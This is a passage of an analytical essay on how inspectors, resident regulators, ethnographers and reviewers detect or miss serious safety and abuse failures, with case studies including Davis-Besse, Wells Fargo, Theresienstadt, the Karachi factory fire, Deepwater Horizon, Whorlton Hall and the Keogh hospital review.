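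Later events supported one of the panel's specific concerns, interference with engineers who work on the FAA's behalf. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, when the panel was finishing its work. The FAA said that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these engineers to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the engineer had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

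After the report came out, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan, which the company delivered at the end of May 2024. In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, attributed the blowout to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. In October 2025, the FAA allowed the company to raise 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 42, after inspectors had reviewed its production lines. That decision reflects the regulator's view of how Boeing builds aircraft. Finding out whether employees have come to trust the reporting channels would require surveying or interviewing them again.

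## What longer stays add: ethnographers and resident inspectors

The panel that examined Boeing interviewed more than 250 people, but its members didn't work alongside them. Ethnographers come closer to that by spending weeks or months watching people at work and talking with them informally. Some regulators station inspectors at a site permanently.

The simplest advantage of a long stay is that it covers more days. Suppose a risky shortcut is visible on one working day in 20, at random. A five-day visit has a 23% chance of including such a day, and a stay of 60 working days has a 95% chance. The extra days help only an observer who would recognize the shortcut as risky.

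### Aircraft carriers and hospital wards

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. Over several years, their group made repeated visits to US Navy aircraft carriers at sea, air traffic controllers and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California to observe how people worked.

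A carrier is formally a strict hierarchy, and at quiet times it works like one. But when aircraft were landing about once a minute, the researchers saw decisions pass to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck was expected to stop the landings if they saw a danger, and would not be punished for a false alarm. A visitor who toured the ship in port might have heard about that rule but would have had no chance to see whether anyone used it.

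The Berkeley group's work is strong evidence that long observation reveals how people really do a job. But the group chose these organizations because of their good records, so its work tells us hardly anything about how often long observation uncovers a serious problem.

*Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues, 2013), a study of the service between 2010 and 2012, is the best source on organizations with a mixed record. It draws on more than 650 hours of observation in hospital wards, emergency units and general practices, 197 interviews in the same places with everyone from board members to nurses, and 107 telephone interviews with senior figures across the service.

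Virtually everyone the researchers interviewed was firmly committed to safe, high-quality care, so asking about commitment could not have distinguished good wards from bad ones. When the researchers observed staff, they did see differences. In many places staff were kind and knew what they were doing and why, but in others they were harried, brusque or preoccupied with paperwork. Both could exist within one organization, so a visitor who sees only two wards may misjudge the hospital as a whole.

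Dixon-Woods and colleagues also found that organizations differed in how they looked for trouble. "Problem-sensing" managers searched for weaknesses, using informal sources as well as the required statistics. They listened to patients and staff, visited wards unannounced, and shadowed employees or swapped jobs with them. They were wary of congratulating themselves. "Comfort-seeking" managers wanted reassurance that all was well and were busy showing outsiders that they complied with the rules. They gathered data from few sources and could dismiss critical staff as whiners.

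These habits affected how managers explained failures. Frontline staff blamed poor systems, thin staffing and weak leadership, while some senior managers, especially the comfort-seeking ones, blamed the frontline staff. Someone who spent the week in such a hospital's boardroom might conclude that the nurses' attitude was the problem.

How the researchers used their time may have mattered more than the length of the study. Their 650 hours covered seven case studies, an average of about 93 hours each, or less than twelve eight-hour days. Ten reviewers who each worked eight hours a day for the nine days of a typical OSART mission would spend 720 hours at a single plant. The researchers watched ordinary work rather than agreeing on the day's facts with a counterpart chosen by management. Their article also doesn't name the hospitals, so managers had less to lose by letting them see the bad wards.

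Dixon-Woods and colleagues combined their sources by discussion rather than by a formal procedure. They did not count how many organizations were comfort-seeking or test whether those organizations went on to harm more patients. Still, short-term visitors can use the distinction by asking how managers learned of their last serious problem and how they treated the person who raised it.

Documents can help check the reply. The researchers read 793 sets of minutes from 71 boards, covering 18 months, and found that the organizations had introduced 144 new procedures. Of these, 73 were meant to raise productivity and 14 concerned safety. A visitor could review one board's minutes in the same way in a day or two.

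Even on long stays, observers have more trouble detecting when staff withhold concerns. *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, a survey of healthcare staff, notes that this is hard to observe because it is a "non-behaviour". An ethnographer could watch a nurse stay silent in meetings for a month without learning whether she had any concerns.

### Rapid ethnography

Few organizations will wait a year for an ethnographer's report, so researchers have developed compressed versions, often called "rapid ethnography". *Benefits and barriers*, a study of a drug consumption room in Athens, is a fairly typical example. The researchers spent six weeks observing, interviewing and running focus groups, and compared what they learned from each method.

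Researchers disagree on how long a "rapid" qualitative study lasts. *Development and application of a qualitative rapid analysis framework* cites suggestions from a few days to six months, and according to *Identifying barriers and potential solutions to improve equitable access*, most take a couple of weeks. Many site visits are about that long.

Researchers doing rapid ethnography save time by narrowing the work. They start with a more sharply defined question than traditional ethnographers do, as *Chances for learning intraprofessional collaboration between residents in hospitals* explains. They also rely more on interviews and less on taking part in daily life, according to *Health professionals learning qualitative research in their workplace*. Both changes make rapid ethnography more like an ordinary culture assessment.

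*Rapid ethnographies in the NHS* (2022) recounts critics' complaints that researchers using the early versions followed structured field guides too closely and left little room for chance discoveries. This is acceptable for many purposes, such as finding out why patients miss appointments, because the team can plan its questions. But a team looking for a hidden problem can't put it in the field guide, because it doesn't yet know what the problem is.

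In *Quick and dirty?*, Vindrola-Padros and Vindrola-Padros (2017) reviewed 26 articles on rapid ethnographies in healthcare. They thought the studies' findings could inform policy and practice, but that many researchers described their methods poorly, especially their data analysis. They also found a lack of reflexivity, the habit of asking how one's own assumptions and presence have shaped the findings. Reflexivity matters on safety visits too, because an engineer who has spent a career in nuclear plants may share the assumptions a visitor is supposed to notice.

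These are weaknesses in how researchers write up their work, and a badly described study can still have correct findings. In 2024, Vindrola-Padros, Black and colleagues published the results of an expert survey and a consensus meeting on what such reports should contain. To measure how much working quickly weakens the findings, someone would have to send a rapid team and a slow one to the same hospital and compare their results.

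How much a short visit misses probably depends on the organization's size. *Using qualitative mixed methods to study small health care organizations* (Phillips, Dwan and colleagues, 2014) describes a rapid method built around a site visit because small clinics have little time for researchers. A visitor can talk to everyone in a twelve-person clinic in two days, but in a company of 2,000 the main difficulty is choosing whom to talk to.

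### What the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, makes site visits but also bases its own inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can walk around, read the plant's reports and follow a problem from month to month. If time on site were enough to reveal serious trouble, these resident inspectors should rarely miss it.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the lid's thick carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining and then the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years.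 It later estimated, with much uncertainty, that the lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months.

Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, examined how the regulator had missed this. Several signs had been available for years, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004):

| Sign | Before the change | From 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaking from an unidentified source | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 |
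| Cleaning boric acid off the air coolers | Seldom necessary | 28 times by May 2001 |
| Filters on the radiation monitors | New ones every month | Clogged hundreds of times, some with rust particles |

The resident inspectors knew about all of these. A manager from FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, said he had also shown one of the two residents a report with pictures of rust-coloured acid deposits on the reactor lid during a shutdown in 2000. The inspector didn't remember it, but told GAO that the pictures would not have worried him at the time, because he did not know what the deposits might mean. The other inspector said he had quite possibly read the report, but would have assumed that the company cleaned the lid as planned. FirstEnergy later recorded the cleaning as complete, but it wasn't.

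Each sign also had an innocent explanation. A faulty valve accounted for most of the leakage in 1998. After the company repaired it, the leak rate stayed at least twice as high as before but was still far below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the crack beside the hole had leaked only about 0.025 gallons a minute. Meanwhile, the company had made cleaning the coolers part of routine maintenance, an example of the normalization of deviance. In 1999, NRC inspection reports described the rust and clogged filters as a "distraction to plant personnel".

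Others at the NRC might have understood what the leaks meant. The agency had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and in 1988 it had asked plants to show that they had programmes to control it. But the people best able to judge the importance of the leaks worked elsewhere, and inspectors didn't routinely pass on information they considered unimportant. The supervisor of the staff who oversaw the 2000 shutdown said he hadn't known about the acid leaks. The regional inspector who followed the work on the lid hadn't known about the NRC's warnings on boric acid. That spring, a new oversight system limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, and the leaks no longer appeared in them.

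The plant's good reputation reduced the scrutiny that might have corrected it. The NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer and gave Davis-Besse only green ratings, the best of four colours, from April 2000 until the discovery. Regional managers sent their scarce staff to plants with known problems, and the post of senior engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for much of the period.

GAO also found that the NRC's inspections did not directly assess safety culture. The NRC later found plenty of evidence that FirstEnergy had put production first. The company had restarted the reactor with leaking parts and let the restart schedule limit how much acid its workers could remove from the lid. For more than a decade it had put off a modification to make the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. A resident inspector could have learned most of this by asking why there was still acid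 on the lid.

The signs may again seem clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since plants file several hundred problem reports a month. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft gave an unbalanced account of the agency's actions. NRC officials also told GAO that, even with better communication, the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern. Some failures are harder to excuse on these grounds, however. In 1999 the NRC cited the plant for poor control of boric acid after several bolts corroded. It accepted the company's plans for improvement but never inspected the steps that were incomplete at the time.

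The discovery began at another plant, the Oconee station in South Carolina, where large cracks were found in the same kind of tubes in early 2001. The NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy negotiated a delay until February 2002. Inspectors had been at the plant daily for years, but the problem was found only after the cracks at Oconee gave people a specific question to check.

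### Examiners inside banks

The inspectors at Davis-Besse did not recognize what they saw, but bank examiners have sometimes recognized a problem and then failed to press it. One possible reason is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it supervises. This can happen without bribes. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, told ProPublica that people naturally want to stay on good terms with those they see every day.

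In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim to find out why the bank had not seen the financial crisis coming, and promised him unlimited access. Beim interviewed dozens of employees. His report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers whose search for consensus watered down the findings. Some staff thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one of them told him. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

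If capture can set in within three weeks, long tenure isn't its only cause. Newcomers may pick it up from colleagues. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that replacing examiners every few years would not be enough to prevent capture if their successors joined the same team.

Beim, an outsider, also learned a good deal about a culture from interviews, but he had unusual advantages. His report was meant to stay secret, which he thought encouraged frankness, and the crisis had already shown that something was wrong. The report became public in 2011 only because a commission investigating the crisis released it among hundreds of other documents.

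The New York Fed then hired more specialist examiners and placed them inside the largest banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in October 2011 and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. The Fed dismissed her after seven months.

Several of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, so that Santander needed less capital and could announce sooner that it had met a European requirement. The head of the Fed's team at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain the Fed's agreement. When a Goldman executive explained that the clause was only for the bank's benefit, the examiners dropped the matter. One of them later worried that pressing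 too hard might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals.

That worry shows how access can lead to dependence. Goldman had volunteered the information, and the examiners wanted it to keep doing so, although the law already required banks to answer their questions.

In another recording, Segarra's boss spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to persuade her to change her conclusion that Goldman had no policy on conflicts of interest. She refused, and the Fed fired her the following week. Segarra says this was retaliation, while the Fed says it was about her performance, and some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. The recordings come from one side of the dispute, but they show officials discussing the deal's faults at length and doing little about them.

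At Wells Fargo, examiners had evidence of a much larger problem. In September 2016 the bank paid a $185 million fine over sales practices that led to up to two million phony accounts, as Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices* reported. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then had a separate office within the agency examine its supervisors' records, which resulted in the *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017).

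At a meeting in January 2010, examiners asked the executive Carrie Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the bank's incentive plans. She replied that the number was high mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners had looked into the cause further.

Her answer could have been right, since a company where people feel free to complain will receive more complaints, but so will a company with more to complain about. The examiners could have told the two apart by checking what had happened in a sample of the 700 cases. Instead they mostly checked whether the bank had a process for handling complaints. They planned to test the incentive plans in 2011 and 2013, but did neither test. In January 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had published two articles about the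 bank's sales practices, they told the bank that a "high-level review" had found nothing in its incentive programme that would encourage aggressive selling.

The OCC's reviewers did not attribute these failures to friendship with the bank. They mentioned too few examiners, scarce guidance on sales incentives and poor record-keeping. Between 2012 and 2016, another part of the OCC sent the team 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices, and the team's files had no documentation for eight of them. Capture and overwork can look much the same from outside, since both lead examiners to accept the bank's explanation and move on.

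### Rotation and outside review

Regulators usually rotate examiners to keep them from growing too close to the organizations they oversee. The New York Fed tries to move its examiners every few years, according to Beim. A US audit in 2024 found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, rotated its examiners in charge but not some of the case managers who oversee large banks. Starling Insights reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later urged the FDIC again to rotate them.

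There is some evidence that assessments change when the supervisor changes. Many American banks have both a state and a federal regulator, which take turns supervising them on a fixed schedule. Neither the bank nor the regulator chooses the timing, so the comparison is fairer than most. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The same banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervision. Banks failed more often in states whose regulators were more lenient relative to the federal ones.

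The study compares two agencies rather than examiners with short and long tenure, and it attributes the results only partly to capture and also to differences in the regulators' staff. It does suggest that a second supervisor with different habits finds or reports things that the first did not. Familiarity itself may have a smaller effect. In the supply-chain audits that Short and colleagues studied, teams with a returning auditor reported only 4% fewer violations.

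Rotation also loses knowledge of what used to be normal at a plant. To notice that leakage of 0.2 gallons a minute was odd at Davis-Besse, an inspector had to know that it used to be 0.06. Someone who arrived in 2000 would have found frequent cleaning of the coolers already accepted as normal. But a newcomer might also have asked why the coolers needed cleaning so often, which a resident of five years may have stopped asking. An overlap between the old inspector and the new one, with the old logs available to both, would preserve some of the old inspector's knowledge and some of the newcomer's readiness to question.

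Rotation may help even before anyone moves. An examiner who expects a successor to read the same files next year has a reason to record bad news now, because the successor may find it anyway. This works only if the files exist and the successor reads them.

Rotation does not remove the temptation of a job with the host. The FDIC's rules require it to review the work of examiners in charge who go to work for a bank they examined in the previous 18 months. GAO found that the FDIC had no process for collecting information on where departing staff were going, so it could not reliably tell when a review was required.

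Outside review can correct errors that rotating inspectors would not, such as a belief shared by the whole team. For example, the Treasury's inspector general re-examined the OCC's record at Wells Fargo in *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021). Like the reviews of Davis-Besse, it came too late to prevent the harm.

Review could happen earlier and cost less if off-site specialists read a sample of the residents' raw notes, including observations that the residents thought too minor to report. At Davis-Besse, the leak rates, the cooler cleanings and the rust in the filters were all on record by the end of 1999. A corrosion engineer who saw these records together could have asked where the acid was coming from without visiting the plant.

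## Cases in which visitors missed or found serious failures

The failures at Davis-Besse are well documented because workers eventually found the hole. Most famous cases of a failed visit came to light in a similar way, when something went badly wrong and people asked who had visited beforehand and what they had noticed. If auditors certify a thousand factories and one with locked doors burns down, investigators and lawyers examine that one. Hardly anyone returns to the other 999, so it remains unclear whether all of them are safe or a hundred also have locked doors. Successful visits are publicized selectively too, since an inspectorate is more likely to issue a press release about a filthy prison than about an average one.

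Cases can show how visitors miss a serious problem a few metres away, but not how often this happens. After a disaster, investigators often reconstruct who walked where, who was in the room and what nobody asked. Few experiments record these details.

### The Red Cross at Theresienstadt

Theresienstadt was a fortress town in German-occupied Bohemia where the Nazis held deported Jews before sending tens of thousands of them on to Auschwitz and other killing sites. On 23 June 1944, three visitors spent a day there. Two were Danes, from the foreign ministry and the Danish Red Cross. The third was Maurice Rossel, a Swiss doctor working for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and his report described conditions as acceptable.

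The SS had staged what the visitors saw. According to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, the organizers checked the whole route several times in advance, ordered prisoners to wear their best clothes, and banned disabled people and war veterans from the street. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes how prisoners also had to plant gardens, paint housing, renovate barracks and rehearse cultural programmes.

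The hosts had plenty of time to prepare. According to a history on the ICRC's blog, negotiations lasted 22 months, beginning in September 1942, when the organization asked for access and the Germans refused. The Nazi authorities postponed the visit five times between the autumn of 1943 and the summer of 1944 while they improved the ghetto's appearance. They gave permission on 19 June, four days before Rossel arrived.

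The ICRC always announced its inspections of prisoner-of-war camps. It knew that commandants could tidy up beforehand, so its delegates normally insisted on talking to prisoners in private. At Theresienstadt the Germans did not allow this. Nazi officials stayed with Rossel throughout, and the only inhabitant he could speak to was Paul Eppstein, the head of the ghetto's Jewish council, who gave a welcome speech. Rossel had been a delegate for about three months and had never before dealt with civilian prisoners.

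It isn't certain that the staging fooled Rossel. According to the ICRC's history, it did not, because his report repeatedly expresses astonishment and mentions food in the ghetto that people couldn't find in Prague. He also made sarcastic remarks to his hosts, and one of his 38 photographs shows part of a concert audience looking at the camera instead of the orchestra. This evidence is thin, since astonishment can be sincere, and in a 1979 interview Rossel refused to retract what he had written. His report followed the format he had learned for prisoner-of-war camps, a factual description of what the hosts showed him. In that format, a delegate who saw through the performance would write much the same report as one who believed it.

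According to the same history, the ICRC feared that the Germans would ban it from other camps if it refused the visit, and it may have sent a junior delegate so that it could later blame his inexperience. A visitor who needs the host's permission for future visits may accept terms that make the current one nearly worthless. The bank examiners who worried that hard questions would make Goldman Sachs less forthcoming were in a similar position, with far less at stake.

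### A certified factory in Karachi

The Pakistani factory fire that Short and colleagues mention happened at Ali Enterprises, a clothing manufacturer in Karachi. The company received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety, on 20 August 2012, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. The fire broke out on 11 September. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that more than 250 people died.

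Two inspectors had visited the Pakistani factory before it burned. At the time of the fire, the windows were barred and only one exit was open, according to a press report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' rights group, that fire extinguishers were put up only on the days when auditors came. If his account is right, managers knew about the audits in advance.

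RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate, said that the factory had met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed substantially different conditions. Some conditions could have changed, since anyone can lock a door or remove an extinguisher within minutes. It would be more surprising if the factory had fitted bars to its windows in those two months. Staging could explain why the inspectors saw extinguishers, but it is a poor explanation for why they would miss anything built into the walls.

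A subcontractor carried out the audit for RINA, one of the companies that issued certificates. Social Accountability International, a nonprofit in New York, was responsible for the standard, and its sister agency oversaw the certifying companies. According to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*, the nonprofit got much of its money from corporations. RINA, the oversight agency and the nonprofit all relied mainly on documents, and the buyers relied on the certificate.

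Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* includes a statement from the German clothing chain KiK, one of the Karachi factory's buyers, that an independent company had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". The early audits may have led to real repairs, but repeating audits until one finds nothing can also produce a clean result by chance. Suppose a factory repairs nothing and each audit has a 30% chance of missing the danger. The chance that at least one of four independent audits comes back clean is then 76%. A buyer that stops at the first clean audit should therefore check that each earlier finding led to an actual repair.

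After the fire, Social Accountability International suspended its work in Pakistan, and its sister agency opened an investigation. RINA did not accept responsibility for the certificate. In 2018, survivors and labour groups filed a complaint in Italy under international guidelines for business. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have required it to pay the families and improve its audits.

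### Executives on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, four executives arrived on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Two came from the oil company BP and two from Transocean, which owned the rig. About seven hours later, while they were still touring it, the well blew out and the rig exploded. The four visitors survived, but the explosion killed eleven workers.

Nobody had staged anything for the executives visiting the Deepwater Horizon. In *Management Walk-Arounds*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that they meant well but thought of safety as "slips, trips and falls" rather than hazards that can destroy a rig. Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* describes them discussing work at height, hand injuries and dropped objects while the crew was testing the pressure in the well. The crew misread that test and concluded that the well was sealed.

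Lack of expertise was part of the problem at Davis-Besse, but these four executives had all worked as drilling engineers or rig managers and knew drilling operations in detail, according to Hopkins's book chapter *Visitas dos gestores*. The chapter also describes several signs, in the hours before the blowout, that the well was not sealed. Unlike most inspectors, the executives had the standing to stop work or demand an explanation.

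Personal safety attracts visitors' attention because they can easily see whether a worker is wearing a harness, and can praise or correct him without implying that he is bad at his job. Someone watching a pressure test sees little more than people around a gauge. To learn anything from the test, the executives would have had to ask what reading the crew expected and what the actual reading was, and to keep asking if the answers didn't fit. That may have felt like interfering on what was officially a "management visibility tour", which was meant at least as much for the workforce to see the managers as for the managers to see the workforce.

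The executives were less at fault than they seem in hindsight, because the people whose job was to interpret the test got it wrong and might have given a visitor a confident but mistaken explanation. Still, a question from someone outside the crew would have improved the chance of catching the error. Hopkins suggests that senior managers use such visits to direct attention to the most significant hazards. On a rig, a manager could identify before arriving what could kill everyone on board that day, and then ask the crew to show how they know it is under control.

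### Repeated inspections at Whorlton Hall

Whorlton Hall was a private hospital in the north of England with 17 beds for adults with learning disabilities or autism, many of whom could say very little. In May 2019, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret footage of staff mocking and mistreating patients. The hospital closed soon afterwards. BBC's *Whorlton Hall* reports that a jury later convicted four carers and cleared five. The judge spoke of a "malign culture".

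The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator whose hospital inspectors Boyd and colleagues studied, had been there many times. Its own page on the hospital, Care Quality Commission's *Cygnet Whorlton Hall*, includes summaries of the inspections from 2016 onwards:

| Inspection | Result |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | Critical draft report, which the CQC did not publish at the time |
| 3–4 March 2016 | "Good" overall, but safety needed improvement |
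| 15 August 2016 | Too few staff at times, and some unclean areas |
| 16 November 2016 | "Requires improvement" |
| 4–5 September 2017 | "Good" |
| 7–8 March 2018 | No rating, but some staff were working shifts of up to 24 hours |
| 12–17 May 2019, prompted by *Panorama* | "Inadequate" |

In September 2017, inspectors saw staff treat patients kindly and respectfully throughout the visit. They accepted that staff used physical restraint only as a last resort, and noted that nobody had complained in the previous year. After *Panorama* raised the alarm, inspectors counted 1,348 uses of restraint in twelve months, or nearly four a day, in a hospital that by then had 13 patients.

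The Care Quality Commission (CQC) asked Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, whether it could have recognized the abuse at Whorlton Hall earlier. *CQC publishes independent review into its regulation of Whorlton Hall* (2020) reports her conclusion that the CQC had followed its procedures. Former staff told her about an "alpha group" of long-serving colleagues who also socialized together. The BBC's *Whorlton Hall abuse* reports that Murphy found this small group had deliberately misled inspectors, and that she heard suggestions that staff had pressed patients to withdraw complaints. Inspectors therefore could not treat an absence of complaints as evidence that patients were safe.

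Whistleblowers also told Murphy that between 2014 and 2016 senior managers had twice moved two ringleaders to other services for months at a time. They said the hospital improved each time the two were away. The managers let them return because there were apparently not enough grounds to dismiss them. An inspector who asked why managers had moved the two might have learned more than one who watched them at work, because they could behave well for two days.

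Patients had almost nobody outside the hospital to tell about abuse. Durham Safeguarding Adults Partnership's *Safeguarding Adults Review on Whorlton Hall* (2022) explains that people in such hospitals rarely have a lasting relationship with an independent professional they trust. When someone alleges abuse, the local authority must then rely on the hospital for much of the information. Local safeguarding teams and health service officials visited numerous times between January 2018 and May 2019, according to The Independent's *NHS and care regulator missed care home abuse of vulnerable patients*, but their visits did not make up for the lack of a trusted outsider.

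According to HSJ's *Draft CQC report had accused Whorlton Hall staff of 'bullying'*, the 2015 draft report shows that the inspectors did know patients had accused staff of bullying. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) held the draft back partly because it thought some of the findings lacked evidence. The CQC acknowledged that a second reviewer, David Noble, had concluded that not publishing it was wrong, but maintained that the inspection had found no evidence of abuse. A regulator has to be careful with accusations it can't prove, but the CQC could have used the draft to decide which patients, relatives and former staff to interview next.

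Murphy's recommendations were mostly about hearing from people who had not spoken, or about finding evidence that did not depend on what people said. She thought unannounced visits, especially in the evenings and at weekends, might have helped. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC releases independent review into Whorlton Hall by Prof Glynis Murphy* lists other changes that might have exposed the abuse, including in-depth interviews with patients and their families, interviews with short-term staff who had left, and cameras. Her second report, published by the Care Quality Commission in December 2020, proposed that no service where staff often restrain patients should get a "good" rating. Under that rule, the hospital's own restraint records would have been a warning that staff could not explain away. The rule would also penalize some hospitals that take the most difficult patients,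 so inspectors would still need to find out why restraint was frequent.

After the CQC revised its methods, the share of hospital services for people with learning disabilities or autism that it rated "inadequate" rose from 4% in 2019 to 13% in 2020. If the services had not changed and the new ratings were correct, the old method had been missing more than two thirds of the inadequate ones. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the pandemic may have changed the services, and inspectors who had just watched *Panorama* may have become harsher as well as more perceptive.

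### What the undercover reporter could see

BBC reporter Olivia Davies worked shifts at Whorlton Hall for two months, according to the BBC's *Whorlton Hall*. CQC inspectors spent eight days there in total from March 2016 to March 2018. Davies's main advantage over them was probably that the carers saw her as a colleague and had no reason to behave better around her, rather than the extra time she spent there. If staff never mistreated a patient in front of an inspector, 80 days of inspection would have revealed no more than eight. Davies also filmed what she saw, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a patient or a carer.

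Inspectors had the authority to demand records, and in May 2019 they used it to count the restraints. They also found that staff lacked the life-support training recommended for people who use restraint, and that the hospital had not properly checked recruits' character and qualifications. A reporter on shift would have had trouble establishing any of this for the whole hospital. However, the inspectors could not talk to patients during that visit because the police were investigating.

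One dramatic success is also weak evidence of how often undercover reporting works, because broadcasters don't make programmes about hospitals where a reporter spent two months and saw nothing wrong. The method involves deceiving everyone on site and filming vulnerable people, which is hard to justify without strong grounds for suspicion. The Independent reported that the CQC nevertheless said it was drawing up plans for how it might use covert surveillance. Its chief executive, Ian Trenholm, had argued that even the most stringent inspections can't be guaranteed to uncover abuse, according to HealthInvestor's *Failing to protect*.

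### The Keogh review of 14 hospital trusts

In February 2013, after an inquiry into appalling care at Mid Staffordshire hospitals, the British government asked Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service in England, to examine other hospitals with high death rates. He chose 14 trusts that had been outliers for two years running on one of two standard measures of mortality. Keogh (2013) reports in *Review into the quality of care and treatment* that many of them had passed repeated inspections.

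Before each visit, analysts compiled data on the trust, including infections, staffing and complaints, and turned the worrying results into questions. A team of 15 to 20 people then spent two or three days there. It included patients, junior doctors and student nurses as well as senior doctors and managers. The reviewers walked the wards and ran about 70 focus groups with staff across the 14 trusts. About 750 members of the public came to open meetings, and more than 1,200 people sent in comments. After each announced visit, reviewers returned unannounced once or twice.

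The reviewers found problems at all 14 trusts. At one, they learned of an unusually high number of stillbirths in March 2013 that nobody had investigated or reported to the board. At another, some staff were working twelve days in a row. At a third, two operating theatres were closed immediately because of the reviewers' concerns. In *Oral Statement*, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that 11 of the 14 would go into "special measures", under which outside teams would help them improve and the authorities could remove managers.

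Hunt also said that the CQC had rated half of the 14 trusts as compliant with basic standards. Since only three trusts escaped special measures, at least four of the seven that the CQC had passed must have been put into them. This comes closer to a fair comparison of two methods than most cases do, because both sets of visitors examined the same hospitals. The comparison is still imperfect because Keogh's teams came later, knew about the death rates, and looked for more than compliance with basic standards.

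The teams used the data to decide where to look, but some of it was misleading, and a desk review would have missed many of the problems they found. In eight of the 14 trusts, the figures did not suggest that the number of nurses on the wards was a particular problem. When reviewers visited, they often found too few nurses, especially at night and at weekends, and the official numbers did not match who was working. Only one trust was an outlier on most measures of patients' experience, but reviewers saw a need for improvement at most of the trusts.

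Staff were often willing to talk if they could do so safely. In several reviews, employees approached the review teams in confidence about staffing and other worries they felt unable to raise with their managers. Reviewers thought the student nurses and junior doctors on the teams helped their peers speak openly. In the few focus groups that mixed junior and senior staff, junior staff held back, and doctors tended to drown out other professions.

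Some trusts had briefed their staff on what to say. Keogh called this ill conceived and wrote that the visiting teams had easily exposed it. The return visits also revealed attempts to fill staffing gaps for the announced visits. However, reviewers can only report the coaching they noticed, so a trust that coached its staff well enough to sound spontaneous would be counted among those that had not coached theirs.

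The review's greatest weakness as evidence is that Keogh picked hospitals already likely to be in trouble. Suppose 80% of such trusts have serious problems. A team that always reported serious problems would be right 80% of the time, even if it couldn't tell good hospitals from bad. The teams never visited a comparison group with ordinary death rates. Keogh wrote that all hospitals have busy wards and difficulty recruiting staff to some extent, so 14 average trusts might also have received long lists of urgent actions. The choice of trusts was also somewhat arbitrary, since the two mortality measures produced completely different lists of outliers.

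It can be hard to tell whether visitors have found a real failure or raised a false alarm. At Burton, the review team heard that staff were not completing death certificates properly and told the CQC, whose inspectors visited on 31 May and judged the trust's record-keeping satisfactory. Either the claim was mistaken or the CQC had again missed a problem.

### An unannounced inspection of Birmingham prison

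From 30 July to 9 August 2018, inspectors made an unannounced visit to Birmingham prison, one of Britain's largest, which the security company G4S ran for the government. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Chief prisons inspector demands urgent government action to tackle appalling violence* (2018) reports that prisoners used drugs openly and staff often did not know where prisoners were. Blood, vomit and cockroaches covered communal areas, and staff and managers seemed to have got used to it. During the inspection, criminals set fire to vehicles in the staff car park, which was meant to be secure.

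The inspectors also asked the prisoners, and 71% said they felt unsafe, according to Public Finance's *MoJ takes over control of G4S run jail* (2018). Two weeks' notice would hardly have been long enough to repair the older wings, where nearly every window was damaged, but it might have led prisoners to stop taking drugs in full view of staff.

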